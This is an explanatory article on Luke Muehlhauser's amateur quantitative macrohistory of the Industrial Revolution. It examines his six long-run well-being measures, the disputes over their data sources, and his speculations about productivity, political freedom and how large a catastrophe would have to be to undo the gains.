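# Luke Muehlhauser's amateur quantitative macrohistory: the Industrial Revolution and transformative AI

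## What Muehlhauser published and what he was asking

*Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory* is a short blog post that Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the American grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published on his personal website in September 2017. Quantitative macrohistory uses numerical series to study very long stretches of history, and Muehlhauser calls himself an amateur at it. The post condenses his much longer companion report, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, in which he charts six measures of human well-being and empowerment over about 3,000 years. He concludes that nothing else in recorded history compares with the change that followed the Industrial Revolution, the shift to mechanised production that began in eighteenth-century Britain.

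Muehlhauser was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley before he joined Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in 2015. He leads its grantmaking on AI governance and international policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* page. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it changed its name in November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

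The report started as one of Muehlhauser's investigations for Open Philanthropy, but he became absorbed in it and elaborated parts of it in his own time. He posted it on his own site as a personal project because vetting and editing it for the organisation's website would have taken more work than it was worth. He noted that it contains only his guesses and opinions, and neither the report nor the post states Open Philanthropy's position. Some of the report is openly unfinished, including an abandoned attempt to estimate what share of humanity lived in slavery at different dates. Most of the caveats are in the report, and in the post Muehlhauser asks readers to consult them before attacking his claims.

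The post does not mention AI, and the report mentions it in a few sentences. The chart entered discussions of AI mainly through a 2019 Open Philanthropy note that used it to show how large a change "transformative AI" would bring.

### The question behind the project

Muehlhauser's interest in three millennia of life expectancy and income came from a practical problem in philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's managing director, had explained the funder's reasoning in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). A funder who wants to do as much good as possible should compare grants by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky suspected that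 much of the best philanthropy looks like the second grant, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures.

His leading example was the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through the developing world in the second half of the twentieth century. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the early research. At a public event in December 2017 (transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half*, 2018), Karnofsky said that a funder could try ten things of that kind, see only one work, and still have a good return. He had acknowledged in 2016 that survivorship bias might make such stories too favorable, because people remember the successes and rarely count the failures. In the current version of the essay, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the funder repeats the Rockefeller example but adds that it suspects its own models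 and intuitions err more often toward optimism.

The report opens with the same case, the Green Revolution. Muehlhauser writes that some people credit it with turning India from a country in famine into a wheat exporter, starting the rise of the "Asian Tigers", and saving more than a billion people from starvation. He took this summary from Karnofsky, and warns in a footnote that the causal effects are hard to establish and that he does not discuss the evidence for them.

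That warning was sensible. African Arguments, in *New research further debunks legend of the Green Revolution*, disputes the claim that the wheat varieties India began to distribute in 1967 prevented a famine. The best-known attempt to measure the overall effect is more favourable. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two blades of grass*, used differences in when the new varieties became available and in how much they helped. They estimate that the varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have reduced the developing world's GDP per capita in 2010 by 17%. The same delay would have added 223 million people to its population, because higher yields slowed population growth. This fits poorly with the idea that there would be a billion fewer people without the new varieties, although a country can have fewer famine deaths and fewer births at once.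 The gain was very large on these estimates, but the evidence that it raised incomes is stronger than the evidence that it saved lives.

Muehlhauser then supposes that some future developments could matter even more than this. If so, a funder looking for rare, very large successes needs to know roughly how large the largest changes have been. He therefore asks how much human well-being differed before and after the Industrial Revolution, whether any other transition in recorded history was comparable, and how bad a catastrophe would have to be to undo the gains. The answers help assess only importance, one of the three criteria Open Philanthropy used to choose its causes. Funding work on an immense development could still be a poor use of money if the funder can't affect it or if others already fund the work. Muehlhauser acknowledges this and leaves those questions for later.

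### "Transformative" change, and how he dates it

Muehlhauser uses "transformative" only for changes as large as those people often attribute to the Industrial Revolution, for better or worse. He adapted the usage from Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI, and concedes that it is not ideal because most people apply the word to much smaller changes. Even the Green Revolution does not qualify. He sets no numerical threshold, but offers the charts as a "loosely quantitative" picture of the size he has in mind. Since the Industrial Revolution is the standard by definition, the empirical question is whether anything else in the historical record was comparable.

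Muehlhauser uses *trajectory change* to mean a lasting bend in the long-run trend of a historical series. A plague that shortened lives for a generation would not count if life expectancy then returned to its old level. He refers readers to the philosopher Nick Beckstead on the value of trajectory changes. An encyclopedia-style entry, *Trajectory change*, reproduces a passage that likens the world's trajectory to a collection of graphs of such things as how rich people are, what technologies they have and how happy they are. Writers on the long-term future use the term for persistent changes in the total value of everything still to come, which are harder to observe than the changes Muehlhauser means.

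Muehlhauser follows the usual view that the Industrial Revolution took place in Britain from roughly 1760 to 1830. His "pre-industrial" era runs from 1000 BCE to 1760 and his "post-industrial" era begins after 1800, which leaves four decades in neither. He uses "post-industrial" to mean after industrialisation had begun, whereas sociologists use it to mean after manufacturing had declined. He stops at 2000 so that series from different sources cover the same span.

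Many of the global curves bend between about 1800 and 1880, toward the end of the British Industrial Revolution or some decades after it. Muehlhauser suggests that the lag arose because industry took time to spread beyond Britain and western Europe, and then took a few more decades in each region to improve the lives of ordinary people. He assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of the bends, but calls that assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove. His subject is the size of the change, and his measurements would hold even if the assumption were wrong. An error about the cause would matter more for the lesson a funder might draw, because knowing what caused the last such development would help in recognising the next.

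### The Malthusian pattern

People invented a great deal before 1760, but average living standards barely rose. The classic explanation comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, and Muehlhauser draws on it when he describes most of the pre-industrial past as a "generally Malthusian equilibrium". A better plough or a new crop raises output per person. Better-fed families raise more surviving children, and the population grows. Because the amount of land stays the same, each additional worker has less of it and adds less to the harvest. Output per person falls back toward its old level, leaving a larger population about as poor as before.

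Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write the core of this as an equation for wages in a pre-modern economy:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α

Here W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed stock of land, L is the number of workers, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much production depends on land. If α is one half and an invention raises A by 10%, wages at first rise by 10% too. But once the workforce has grown by 21%, the wage is back where it started, since 1.1 divided by the square root of 1.21 is 1. Total output is then also 21% higher, shared among 21% more people.

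The mechanism also works in reverse. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues, including the Black Death, halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that productivity did not grow over that period. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the historian Willem Jongman calls the Black Death "a blessing in disguise for the survivors". Jongman puts pre-industrial incomes between near subsistence and about three times that level. He counts Rome in the late Republic and early Empire as a rare case of real growth, along with the Dutch Republic and England in the centuries just before industrialisation.

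Incomes fell back toward subsistence slowly, however. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised English population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and that the population needed more than a century to recover half of a loss from plague. Several generations could therefore live well above the old level before population growth brought incomes back down. They also estimate that English productivity began rising around 1600, by 2% per decade until 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. So in England, at least, the escape from subsistence began well before the steam engine. This does not contradict Muehlhauser's dating, which concerns living standards across the world, but it is a reason to look for the causes before 1760.

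Malthus explains why gains did not last. Another part of the answer may be that they led to so few further gains, which is the view of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 economics prize. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarises his argument that inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew that a technique worked but not why, which made it hard to build on. Income per person in Sweden and Britain hardly grew between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, despite the printing press. After the early nineteenth century, annual growth of almost 2% became normal in many industrialised countries, enough to double incomes within a working life.

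### What he wanted to measure

Income is only part of what Muehlhauser meant by well-being. Without aiming at philosophical precision, he listed the aspects that seemed most fundamental to him:

- subjective well-being, which includes positive feelings, satisfaction with one's life and a sense of meaning
- physical health
- economic well-being
- empowerment to live the life one wants, through energy, technology and political freedom
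- social well-being, such as trust, good relationships and participation in a community

He explains the three kinds of empowerment with the example of building one's own house. Power tools make the job easier, but they need energy to run, someone must have invented them, and other people must not interfere.

He left education off the list because he regards it mainly as a means to the other things on it. If two medieval labourers both double their wages by learning new skills, and only one learns to read in the process, the doubled income seems to him the more important change for both. He also considered only humans, for simplicity, though he wanted to look at other animals at some point.

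Muehlhauser found no usable long-run data on subjective or social well-being, because researchers began measuring them only recently. The six series in his chart cover the other items on his list, which are closer to health, wealth and power than to happiness. This gap is serious because he considers subjective well-being arguably the most important item, and he is unsure whether it improved as dramatically as the others. People who live today in conditions like those of the pre-industrial majority report much lower well-being than the median person. But people also adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs.

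### The three speculations

From this material the post draws three conclusions:

1. Human well-being was awful by modern standards until the Industrial Revolution, after which most of the things people care about became vastly better within a century or two.
2. Given complete data, a factor analysis (a statistical method that explains many correlated measures by a few underlying variables) would trace most of the variation in human well-being across recorded history to productivity and, secondarily, to political freedom.
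3. It would probably take the deaths of something like 15% of the world's population, or even more, to knock civilisation off its present upward course, at least by way of deaths alone.

Muehlhauser was not equally confident in the three speculations. He expected the first to surprise few readers, least of all those who had studied economic history, and called it speculative mainly because the long-run estimates are uncertain and his choice of measures is debatable. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff replied on his own blog that same month with *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) and wrote that Muehlhauser got "a whole lot right" about history. Muehlhauser described all three speculations as "pretty unstable", especially the second and third, and thought it probably wouldn't take much study or debate for him to revise them heavily or abandon them.

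## The six measures and the claim that nothing else compares

Muehlhauser's summary chart overlays six curves from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, each with its own vertical axis. All six stay near the bottom for about 2,800 years and then climb steeply. He says health, income, energy and freedom could easily have drifted up and down independently instead. But the early part of the chart contains few measurements. Muehlhauser drew the pre-1800 lines for life expectancy, extreme poverty and democracy himself because he had no global data series to plot. His income figures are an economist's inferences from population growth, and his figures for energy and military power are a historian's estimates for the most developed regions.

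### Life expectancy and democracy

Muehlhauser measures health by life expectancy at birth, because it combines the effects of hunger, disease, violence and accidents in one number. He understood historians to believe that the world average fluctuated between 25 and 30 years before industrialisation and probably rose slightly, so he drew a slowly rising line. The estimates he collected are regional and scattered: 22 years for Benedictine monks in fifteenth-century Canterbury, 22 to 35 for ancient China, and 26 for families in Qing China between 1644 and 1739. The demographer Ansley Coale estimated 20 to 35 for Europe by working out what birth and death rates must have been for the population to stay roughly stable. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky found papers on ancient Rome that offered little more than "between 20 and 30".

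These estimates can't show that the world average was steady, but they limit how high it could have been. If it had risen from the bottom of Coale's range to the top, it would have gained 15 years, and then another 31 to reach about 66 in 2000.

The democracy curve shows the share of the world's people living in a democracy, according to Polity IV, a dataset that rates political regimes from 1800 onward. The share in 1800 was 0.69%, and Muehlhauser enters zero for every earlier year. He concedes that this is "somewhat inaccurate", but is confident that Polity's definition would have given a figure close to zero anyway. In 2018, after Vox covered the project, the anthropologist Carwil Bjork-James objected on Twitter (as CarwilBJ) that this counts every non-state society as undemocratic, and pointed to the Iroquois. He is right, though including such societies would probably change the height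 of the curve little, since they held a small share of world population by 1800. The measure is still narrower than the "political freedom" it stands for. Muehlhauser would have preferred to use the share of people not enslaved, but lacked the data.

### Extreme poverty

The poverty estimates begin in 1820 and come from a 2002 reconstruction of world incomes by François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, which the economist Max Roser joined to modern World Bank figures. The poverty threshold is a dollar a day, adjusted for the cost of living. For earlier centuries, Muehlhauser drew a line to represent a very slow rise in the share of people above the threshold. Bjork-James correctly complained that the source does not work backwards from 1820, though Muehlhauser openly says that precise estimates start then.

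The more serious dispute is over the level in 1820. Popular graphs built on the same reconstruction put about 90% of humanity in extreme poverty before the nineteenth century. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, argue that this is unlikely. Bourguignon and Morrisson assumed that household consumption grew in step with GDP per person. That assumption fails when people lose things they never paid for. If a colonial government encloses a forest for timber, GDP goes up even though villagers lose the food and fuel they gathered there.

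Sullivan and Hickel prefer a poverty line based on the cost of basic needs, which are the cheapest diet that supplies 2,100 calories and 50 grams of protein a day, and some clothing, housing, fuel and lighting. Using a line of this kind, the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that extreme poverty in England was 20–30% in 1290 and 5–10% in 1688, and that it was 23% in the Indian region of Bihar in 1810. Michail Moatsos, who also prices basic needs, estimates 72% for the whole world in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel reject his figure as well, because he too extrapolates the incomes of the poor from national growth rates.

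England was richer than most places, and Sullivan and Hickel acknowledge that Bihar may not represent India. Their wage evidence covers unskilled urban labourers, whom they assume to have worked 250 days or 12 months a year, while most people lived in the countryside. Defenders of the older figures reply that economic historians do try to count production outside the market. Hickel had already argued in 2019, in *A response to Noah Smith about global poverty*, that the data leave out what people obtained from commons, household production and gifts. This unsettled dispute makes poverty the weakest of the six curves. Its level in 1820 may be much too high, and its direction may even be wrong for India, where Allen's figures and later surveys show extreme poverty rising from 23% in 1810 to more than half the population in the 1980s.

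### How DeLong inferred past incomes

A formula generates the dips and recoveries that make the income curve look more like data. DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, started from Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per person, which went back to 1820. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. DeLong assumed that the same relation held in earlier ages and used it to calculate income from population growth.

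For example, DeLong's population figures, which come from the economist Michael Kremer, are 320 million for 1100 and 360 million for 1200, 1250 and 1300. Because the population had stopped growing, his formula implies that people had become poorer, and his estimate of income per person falls by a third between 1000 and 1300, from $133 to $89. The GDP data that Karnofsky consulted show income rising by about 20% over the same three centuries. For the eighteenth century, DeLong's series shows the world average rising by 19%. But the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work, has income in China falling by 43% between 1700 and 1820, according to Sullivan and Hickel. These figures are hard to reconcile because China was such a large part of the world. Muehlhauser enlarges the pre-industrial ups and downs in a separate chart, but they may not have happened at the times shown, or at all.

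A second step in DeLong's method makes the later rise in income larger. Maddison valued past output at recent prices, which ignores that no amount of money could buy an antibiotic in 1800. DeLong estimated that three-quarters of world spending now goes on commodities that did not exist then. He therefore credited the period since 1800 with an additional fourfold increase in output per person, a choice he called "somewhat arbitrary". Because the benchmark year is 1990, the adjustment lowers past incomes rather than raising recent ones. Income in 1800 is $195 with the adjustment and $722 without it, and every figure before 1800 shrinks in the same proportion. DeLong published both series, and Muehlhauser charted the adjusted one. Between 1800 and 2000, income rises about 33-fold in the adjusted series and 8.5-fold in the other.

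The adjustment also moves the bend. In DeLong's table it adds about 41% every half-century from 1800 onward and nothing before. Income grows by 54% between 1800 and 1850 with the adjustment and by 9% without it, the same as in each of the two preceding half-centuries. The unadjusted curve turns sharply upward only after 1850. That is still between 1800 and 1880, where Muehlhauser places the bends, but the abrupt corner at 1800 in his income chart comes from the adjustment.

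New goods make people better off, and DeLong writes that he would be extremely unhappy to keep his income but be able to buy only what existed before 1800. But his correction for new goods starts in 1800, so it gives no extra value to earlier inventions such as printed books and spectacles. AI Impacts used the unadjusted series in *Historical economic growth trends*. The unadjusted series is also closer to Maddison's long-run estimates, which, according to the data company Knoema, show world income per person growing 13-fold between 1 CE and 2008. DeLong's unadjusted series grows 15-fold between 1 CE and 2000, and his adjusted series grows 60-fold.

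### Morris's estimates for the cores

The remaining two curves come from the Stanford historian Ian Morris, who built an index of "social development" to explain why the West came to dominate the world. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) scores societies on energy capture, organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. The leading society in 2000 gets 250 points on each. Morris scores only the core of the West and the core of the East, the most developed region of each at a given date. Muehlhauser used the energy and war-making figures from a later version.

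Energy capture includes all the energy people take from their environment as food, fuel and raw materials. Morris puts it at 20,000 kilocalories per person per day in the Western core in 1000 BCE, 31,000 at the height of Rome, 25,000 in 800 CE, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000. He started from six rough figures that the geoscientist Earl Cook published without sources in 1971, and adjusted them using archaeology, wages and comparisons with better-documented societies. He admits this requires "constant guesswork". The core also moves from the eastern Mediterranean to Italy and back, later to north-western Europe and finally to North America, so the last rise in the curve is from Britain's figure in 1800 to the United States' figure in 2000. Japan, the Eastern core in 2000, captured 104,000 kilocalories, less than half the American figure. Muehlhauser guesses that a world curve would bend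 somewhat more gently.

War-making capacity is a score for a society's destructive power, based on how many fighters it can field, adjusted for their weapons, speed, defences and supplies. Morris worked backwards from the United States in 2000. He judged Western power in 1900 to have been one-fiftieth as great, a ratio he calls "no more than a guesstimate" and thinks could just as well be one-hundredth. For 1800 he divided by another ten. The Western scores are 0.12 for Rome in 1 CE, 0.04 in 700, 0.50 in 1800, 5 in 1900 and 250 in 2000. On a linear axis, the curve in 1900 is at only 2% of its height in 2000, so most of its rise came well after the bend that Muehlhauser describes.

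The war scores are points for destructive power. Bjork-James mistakenly wrote that the project measures war in "some kind of energy unit" instead of by the number of people armies can kill, perhaps from confusing the two Morris series. Muehlhauser chose the measure as a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and because historians have unusually good records of war.

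### Linear and ratio scales

A linear axis shows how much a quantity grew in absolute terms, while a ratio (logarithmic) axis shows by what factor it grew. Muehlhauser's main charts are linear. In his reply, Freitas-Groff pointed out that steady exponential growth also looks flat and then explosive on a linear axis, and that where the explosion seems to start depends on the scale. The table compares the two scales, using the lowest and highest values between 1000 BCE and 1800. Each doubling counts as one unit on the ratio scale, so a fourfold rise counts as two.

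| Measure | Range to 1800 | Value in 2000 | Later rise divided by earlier range | Doublings within earlier range | Doublings after 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, years | 25–30 | 66 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Income, with new goods | $89–195 | $6,539 | 60 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Income, without new goods | $331–722 | $6,103 | 14 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Energy capture, Western core, kcal | 20,000–38,000 | 230,000 | 11 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
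| War-making capacity, Western core, points | 0.03–0.50 | 250 | 531 | 4.1 | 9.0 |

Poverty and democracy don't fit the comparison because both are percentages, which can't exceed 100, and no ratio can be calculated for a democracy curve that starts at zero.

On the linear scale, the modern rise is between seven and several hundred times as large as the entire earlier range. On the ratio scale it is only roughly two to four and a half times as large, but it took two centuries, while the earlier range covers twenty-eight centuries. War-making capacity doubled about once every 700 years before 1800 and about once every 22 years afterwards.

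The appropriate scale depends on the measure. An added year of life is worth about as much whether it is the thirty-first or the sixty-first, so the linear scale suits life expectancy better. The ratio scale is better for income because, as Muehlhauser says when explaining his interest in poverty, $500 does far more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone with $50,000 a year. On these scales, life expectancy rose by seven times its earlier range, and income by three to five times its earlier range. Both figures support him, although neither is as dramatic as the income chart.

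His chart also begins two thousand years after the earliest written records, but this matters little for the conclusion. In Morris's estimates, energy capture in the Western core rose from 12,000 kilocalories in 3000 BCE to 20,000 in 1000 BCE, again less than one doubling.

### From the curves to the conclusion

These curves support the conclusion that nothing else in recorded history compares only if the estimates are good enough, they measure well-being, and the early flatness is real. Crediting the Industrial Revolution also requires that it caused the curves to bend upward.

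The estimates are easy to criticize. Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* points out that nobody tried to calculate national income systematically until at least the seventeenth century. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures are among the most widely used, said of their early numbers that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often", in a passage that Coefficient Giving quotes. Agreement between sources doesn't add much, because Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes. The six curves bend together, but they are fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because the income and poverty curves both use Maddison's GDP figures after 1820 and Morris describes war-making capacity as a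 function of energy capture.

Muehlhauser's best reply is that his conclusion would hold even if the data contained very large errors. Morris makes this argument about war, where doubling or halving a score of 0.1 makes no visible difference next to a score of 250. The argument also works for life expectancy, since no plausible ancient average comes near 66 years. It works less well for poverty, where the disputed figures for 1820 differ by tens of percentage points.

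It is less clear whether the series measure well-being. Bjork-James called energy capture and war-making capacity "essentially the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself", and noted that mid-century anthropologists had briefly treated energy per person as a measure of progress. Morris would not use his index to measure well-being either. He writes that modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan, but that this implies nothing about whether its people are happier.

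The origin of farming is a reason to take the objection seriously. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Karnofsky guesses that life became noticeably worse when people took up agriculture, though he is not confident. Settled societies brought formal hierarchy, more slavery and perhaps twice the rate of violent death, and he found no clear early benefit for the average person. Yet on Morris's figures, energy capture in the Western core more than doubled between 10,000 and 3000 BCE. If Karnofsky is right, people gained power over their environment for thousands of years while their lives got worse. Muehlhauser names the agricultural revolution as the best rival to the industrial one, but largely sets it aside because it predates recorded history and the data are so limited.

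Still, the conclusion does not depend on energy or weapons. Life expectancy more than doubled, and valuing a longer life does not require an industrial idea of progress. According to a survey Muehlhauser quotes, a quarter to a third of children in sixteenth-century England, Sweden and Switzerland died before the age of five.

Happiness is the main gap in the measures. Muehlhauser suspects that a reader's guess about it will depend on their view of the Easterlin paradox, the disputed finding that rising national income does not make a country happier over time. Even if we had survey answers from the past, they would be hard to compare with today's, because researchers have mostly not checked whether questions about happiness mean the same thing across cultures and long periods. In his table of trends before 1800, Karnofsky writes "unknown" for mental health, self-assessed well-being, friendship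 and community, job satisfaction, and meaning.

Karnofsky warns that a flat line in his own chart means something closer to missing data than to a constant quality of life. He calls the time between the rise of agriculture and about 1300 the "mystery period". The same warning applies to every line that Muehlhauser drew in. Freitas-Groff adds that errors probably grow further back in time, so slow early growth could have gone undetected. An ancient historian writing on Book and Sword is baffled by the claim that income per person did not grow before 1800 or 1900 (*Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, 2015).

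Heights estimated from skeletons provide a way to check early income estimates without relying on population growth. In Equitable Growth's 2014 reprint of his paper, DeLong admits that, lacking data, he made up early incomes "out of thin air" based on slow population growth, and then tests the result against height. He writes that adult men in the pre-industrial farming world averaged about 63 inches, compared with 69 today, with no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. Karnofsky gives higher figures for European men, about 65 to 67 inches, but also sees no clear increase. Muehlhauser left height out because he could not estimate the world average confidently enough. Height is probably the best evidence that ordinary living standards had no lasting upward trend before the industrial age, although it can't rule out long swings.

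Much can change while living standards stay flat. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, DeLong now measures technology by multiplying average income by the square root of population, so that supporting more people at the same standard counts as progress. By this index, whose values he describes as guesses, technology grew nearly fivefold between 1000 BCE and 1770. Most of the gain went to supporting a larger population, as in Malthus's model. Morris also rejects the view that little happened between the invention of farming and the steam engine. DeLong and Morris describe what societies could do, whereas Muehlhauser asks how well the average person lived, so all three can be right.

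Muehlhauser assumes that industrialisation was the cause. The best evidence he offers is that income and life expectancy turned upward first in the countries that industrialised first, and later in China and India. However, anything else that spread outward from the same countries, such as vaccination or sanitation, would leave a similar pattern. Every country now has a life expectancy at least as high as the best in 1800, including countries with little industry of their own. This complicates his assumption but doesn't refute it, because the countries with little industry got their vaccines and drugs from industrial economies.

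The dates also complicate the claim. DeLong puts the great break at 1870, when his estimate of technological growth jumps from about 0.33% a year to at least 2.1%. Sullivan and Hickel date the improvement in welfare to the 1880s in north-western Europe and the mid-twentieth century in much of the rest of the world, and credit much of it to organised labour, anti-colonial movements and public services. All these dates fall at least forty years after the conventional end of the Industrial Revolution. If the Industrial Revolution was the main cause, much of its effect must have come through later inventions and political changes that the first factories did not make inevitable.

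## Productivity, political freedom and catastrophe: the second and third speculations

The six curves rise together after 1800, so it is hard to know how many separate things they measure. Muehlhauser's second speculation is that they mainly measure two, productivity and political freedom. He did not run the factor analysis that would test this, and the data for it do not exist.

### What a factor analysis does

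A factor analysis works from the correlations among the measures. With a single underlying factor, the model for each measure is

x_i = λ_i · f + e_i

Here x_i is the measure, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, f is the factor that all the measures share, and e_i is the part peculiar to that measure. The loading λ_i is the correlation between the measure and the factor, and its square is the share of the measure's variance that the factor explains. The predicted correlation between two measures is the product of their loadings, so if income and energy capture each had a loading of 0.9, they should correlate at 0.81. When one factor leaves large correlations unexplained, the analyst adds a second. The analyst then has to name each factor by looking at which measures load heavily on it.

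Muehlhauser put productivity first because technology, energy use and wealth reinforce one another and generally improve health. His second factor, political freedom, is harder to infer from the chart, since the democracy curve rises with the others. He included it because of slavery, which he considers a more important measure of political freedom than democracy. He guessed that the enslaved share of humanity was low near the start of recorded history, rose until about 500 CE, and held steady or fell somewhat until 1500. It then rose sharply with the international slave trade and collapsed as abolition spread. Such a curve might not track the other measures well until about 1900.

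### The slavery curve he could not draw

Muehlhauser had tried to replace this guess with data. He planned to collect every scholarly estimate of what share of a region's people were enslaved, combine these with population figures, and fill each gap with the estimate for the most similar time and place. Once he had covered perhaps 40% of humanity at each date, he would guess the rest more quickly and ask historians of slavery to correct the result. He gathered many estimates but did not come close to finishing.

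In his notes, he changes his mind about the shape of the curve. He began with Steven Pinker's count of states that had abolished slavery, which starts with Iceland in 1117, grows very slowly until about 1775 and then climbs fast, much like the other curves. Then he read in Payne's *A History of Force* that serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery in France by around 1200, and that about a tenth of England's population were slaves before the Norman Conquest, after which slavery faded there. This suggested that the curve turned upward much earlier. Further reading moved his estimate back toward the nineteenth century. Slavery flourished in the Islamic world while it declined in northern Europe, many forms of serfdom arguably left people not much freer than slavery did, and most places gave up slavery only under pressure from Britain and other European powers. He ran out of time to settle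 the question.

The answer affects the second speculation. The historian Seymour Drescher, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that slavery within Africa reached its greatest extent after the Americas closed to enslaved Africans in the 1850s and 1860s, and that historians estimate slaves made up between a fifth and a half of the population in many areas. The highest present-day figure Muehlhauser found is 0.6% of the world's people, under a broader definition of slavery. If the world share was still high in the nineteenth century and then fell this far, the slavery curve moved most in the same two centuries as the other six curves. A factor analysis would then assign much of that movement to the first factor.

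Another difficulty is that a factor must be shared by several measures. If slavery alone departed from the other curves, the model would include the departure in e_i, the part specific to that measure. A second factor for political freedom would require other measures of freedom that moved with slavery but not with income. Muehlhauser's only other measure of freedom is democracy, which moves with income.

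### Why one factor would dominate anyway

The first half of the speculation has the opposite problem: it would be too easy to confirm. Suppose six series varied randomly and independently around fixed levels for twenty-eight centuries, then all shifted ten standard deviations higher for the last two. With one reading per century, any two of them would correlate at about 0.86, and a single factor would explain about 86% of the variance. This would be true whether the six had driven one another upward or had merely risen at the same time. World averages that all rose sharply together therefore can't show that productivity drove the rest.

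A better test would compare many societies at each date, since countries differ in when and how far they changed. The economic historian Auke Rijpma (2014) did this in *A composite view of well-being since 1820*, which combined measures such as income, height, schooling, democracy and homicide into one index. The chapter is part of the OECD's *How Was Life?*, which covers 25 major countries and eight regions with more than 80% of the world's people. At the volume's launch, its editor van Zanden (2014) called the index experimental. Most of the measures correlated very strongly with GDP per person, but those for inequality, personal security and the environment did not.

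Rijpma's *A composite view on inequality and well-being*, in the second volume, extended the index to ten measures and published the loadings, which he describes as largely unchanged from 2014. Life expectancy has a loading of 0.99 and average years of education 0.95. Height, real wages, GDP per person and democracy have loadings between 0.73 and 0.76. Extreme poverty and working hours both have loadings of −0.77, negative because they fall as the other measures rise. Biodiversity has a loading of −0.35 and the homicide rate only −0.13.

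These numbers give Muehlhauser one strong common factor, but "productivity" is a doubtful name for it. Based on the squared loadings, the factor explains about 98% of the variation in life expectancy and only about 55% of the variation in GDP per person. Rijpma (2016) used seven indicators in a related working paper, *What can't money buy?*, and found that improvements over time unconnected with GDP made up an important part of the gains. People in a country could live longer than their grandparents had at the same income, presumably because medical knowledge had spread.

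Political freedom isn't distinct from the other measures either, since democracy loads on the main factor almost exactly as heavily as income does. Rijpma reports only one factor, so he can't exclude a second. He acknowledges that the method favours highly correlated measures and can mislead when each one captures something unique. Homicide is the most distinct measure in his results, and Muehlhauser did not chart it separately.

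Gaps between countries are better evidence for a separate political dimension. *Inequality Beyond GDP* (2022), which covers between 115 and 162 countries from 1870 to 2015, finds that differences in health and education shrank steadily from the late 1920s. Differences in political and civil liberties, weighted by population, kept growing until 1970. Differences in income grew until late in the twentieth century and fell only after 1990. On this evidence, freedom followed a different course from income and health, but income and health also differed from each other, which is awkward for a theory in which productivity accounts for both.

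Rijpma's data begin in 1820, so they miss almost all of the period the speculation covers. The closest analysis for earlier times is by Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They coded 414 societies from 30 regions at hundred-year intervals, starting as early as 9600 BCE and ending no later than 1900. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. They then ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted combination of measures with the largest variance.

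They had expected two dimensions, one for size and hierarchy and another for everything else. Instead, a single component captured 77.2% of the variance, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally to it. They also predicted the characteristics of societies in each region using models fitted to the rest of the world. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, median accuracy ranged from 0.08 for Southeast Asia to 0.91 for North America. The shared modern bend can't explain the result, because the data stop by 1900 and come from many separate regions.

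It shows that many features of a society can move together for thousands of years, but those features do not include well-being. An empire with a bigger capital, more officials and a more advanced currency gets a higher score however well or badly its subjects live. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, large groups, cities and political hierarchies often coincided with high wealth inequality. Later work has also complicated the idea of a single dimension. In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) analysed 271 societies from a derivative of the same databank and found two broad types containing five smaller clusters.

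Muehlhauser thought the best reason to doubt his second speculation was the lack of long-run data on happiness, meaning and community, any of which might have been a major factor. The speculation therefore remains a guess. The evidence since 1820 favours one broad factor that includes political freedom.

### The deadliest events in recorded history

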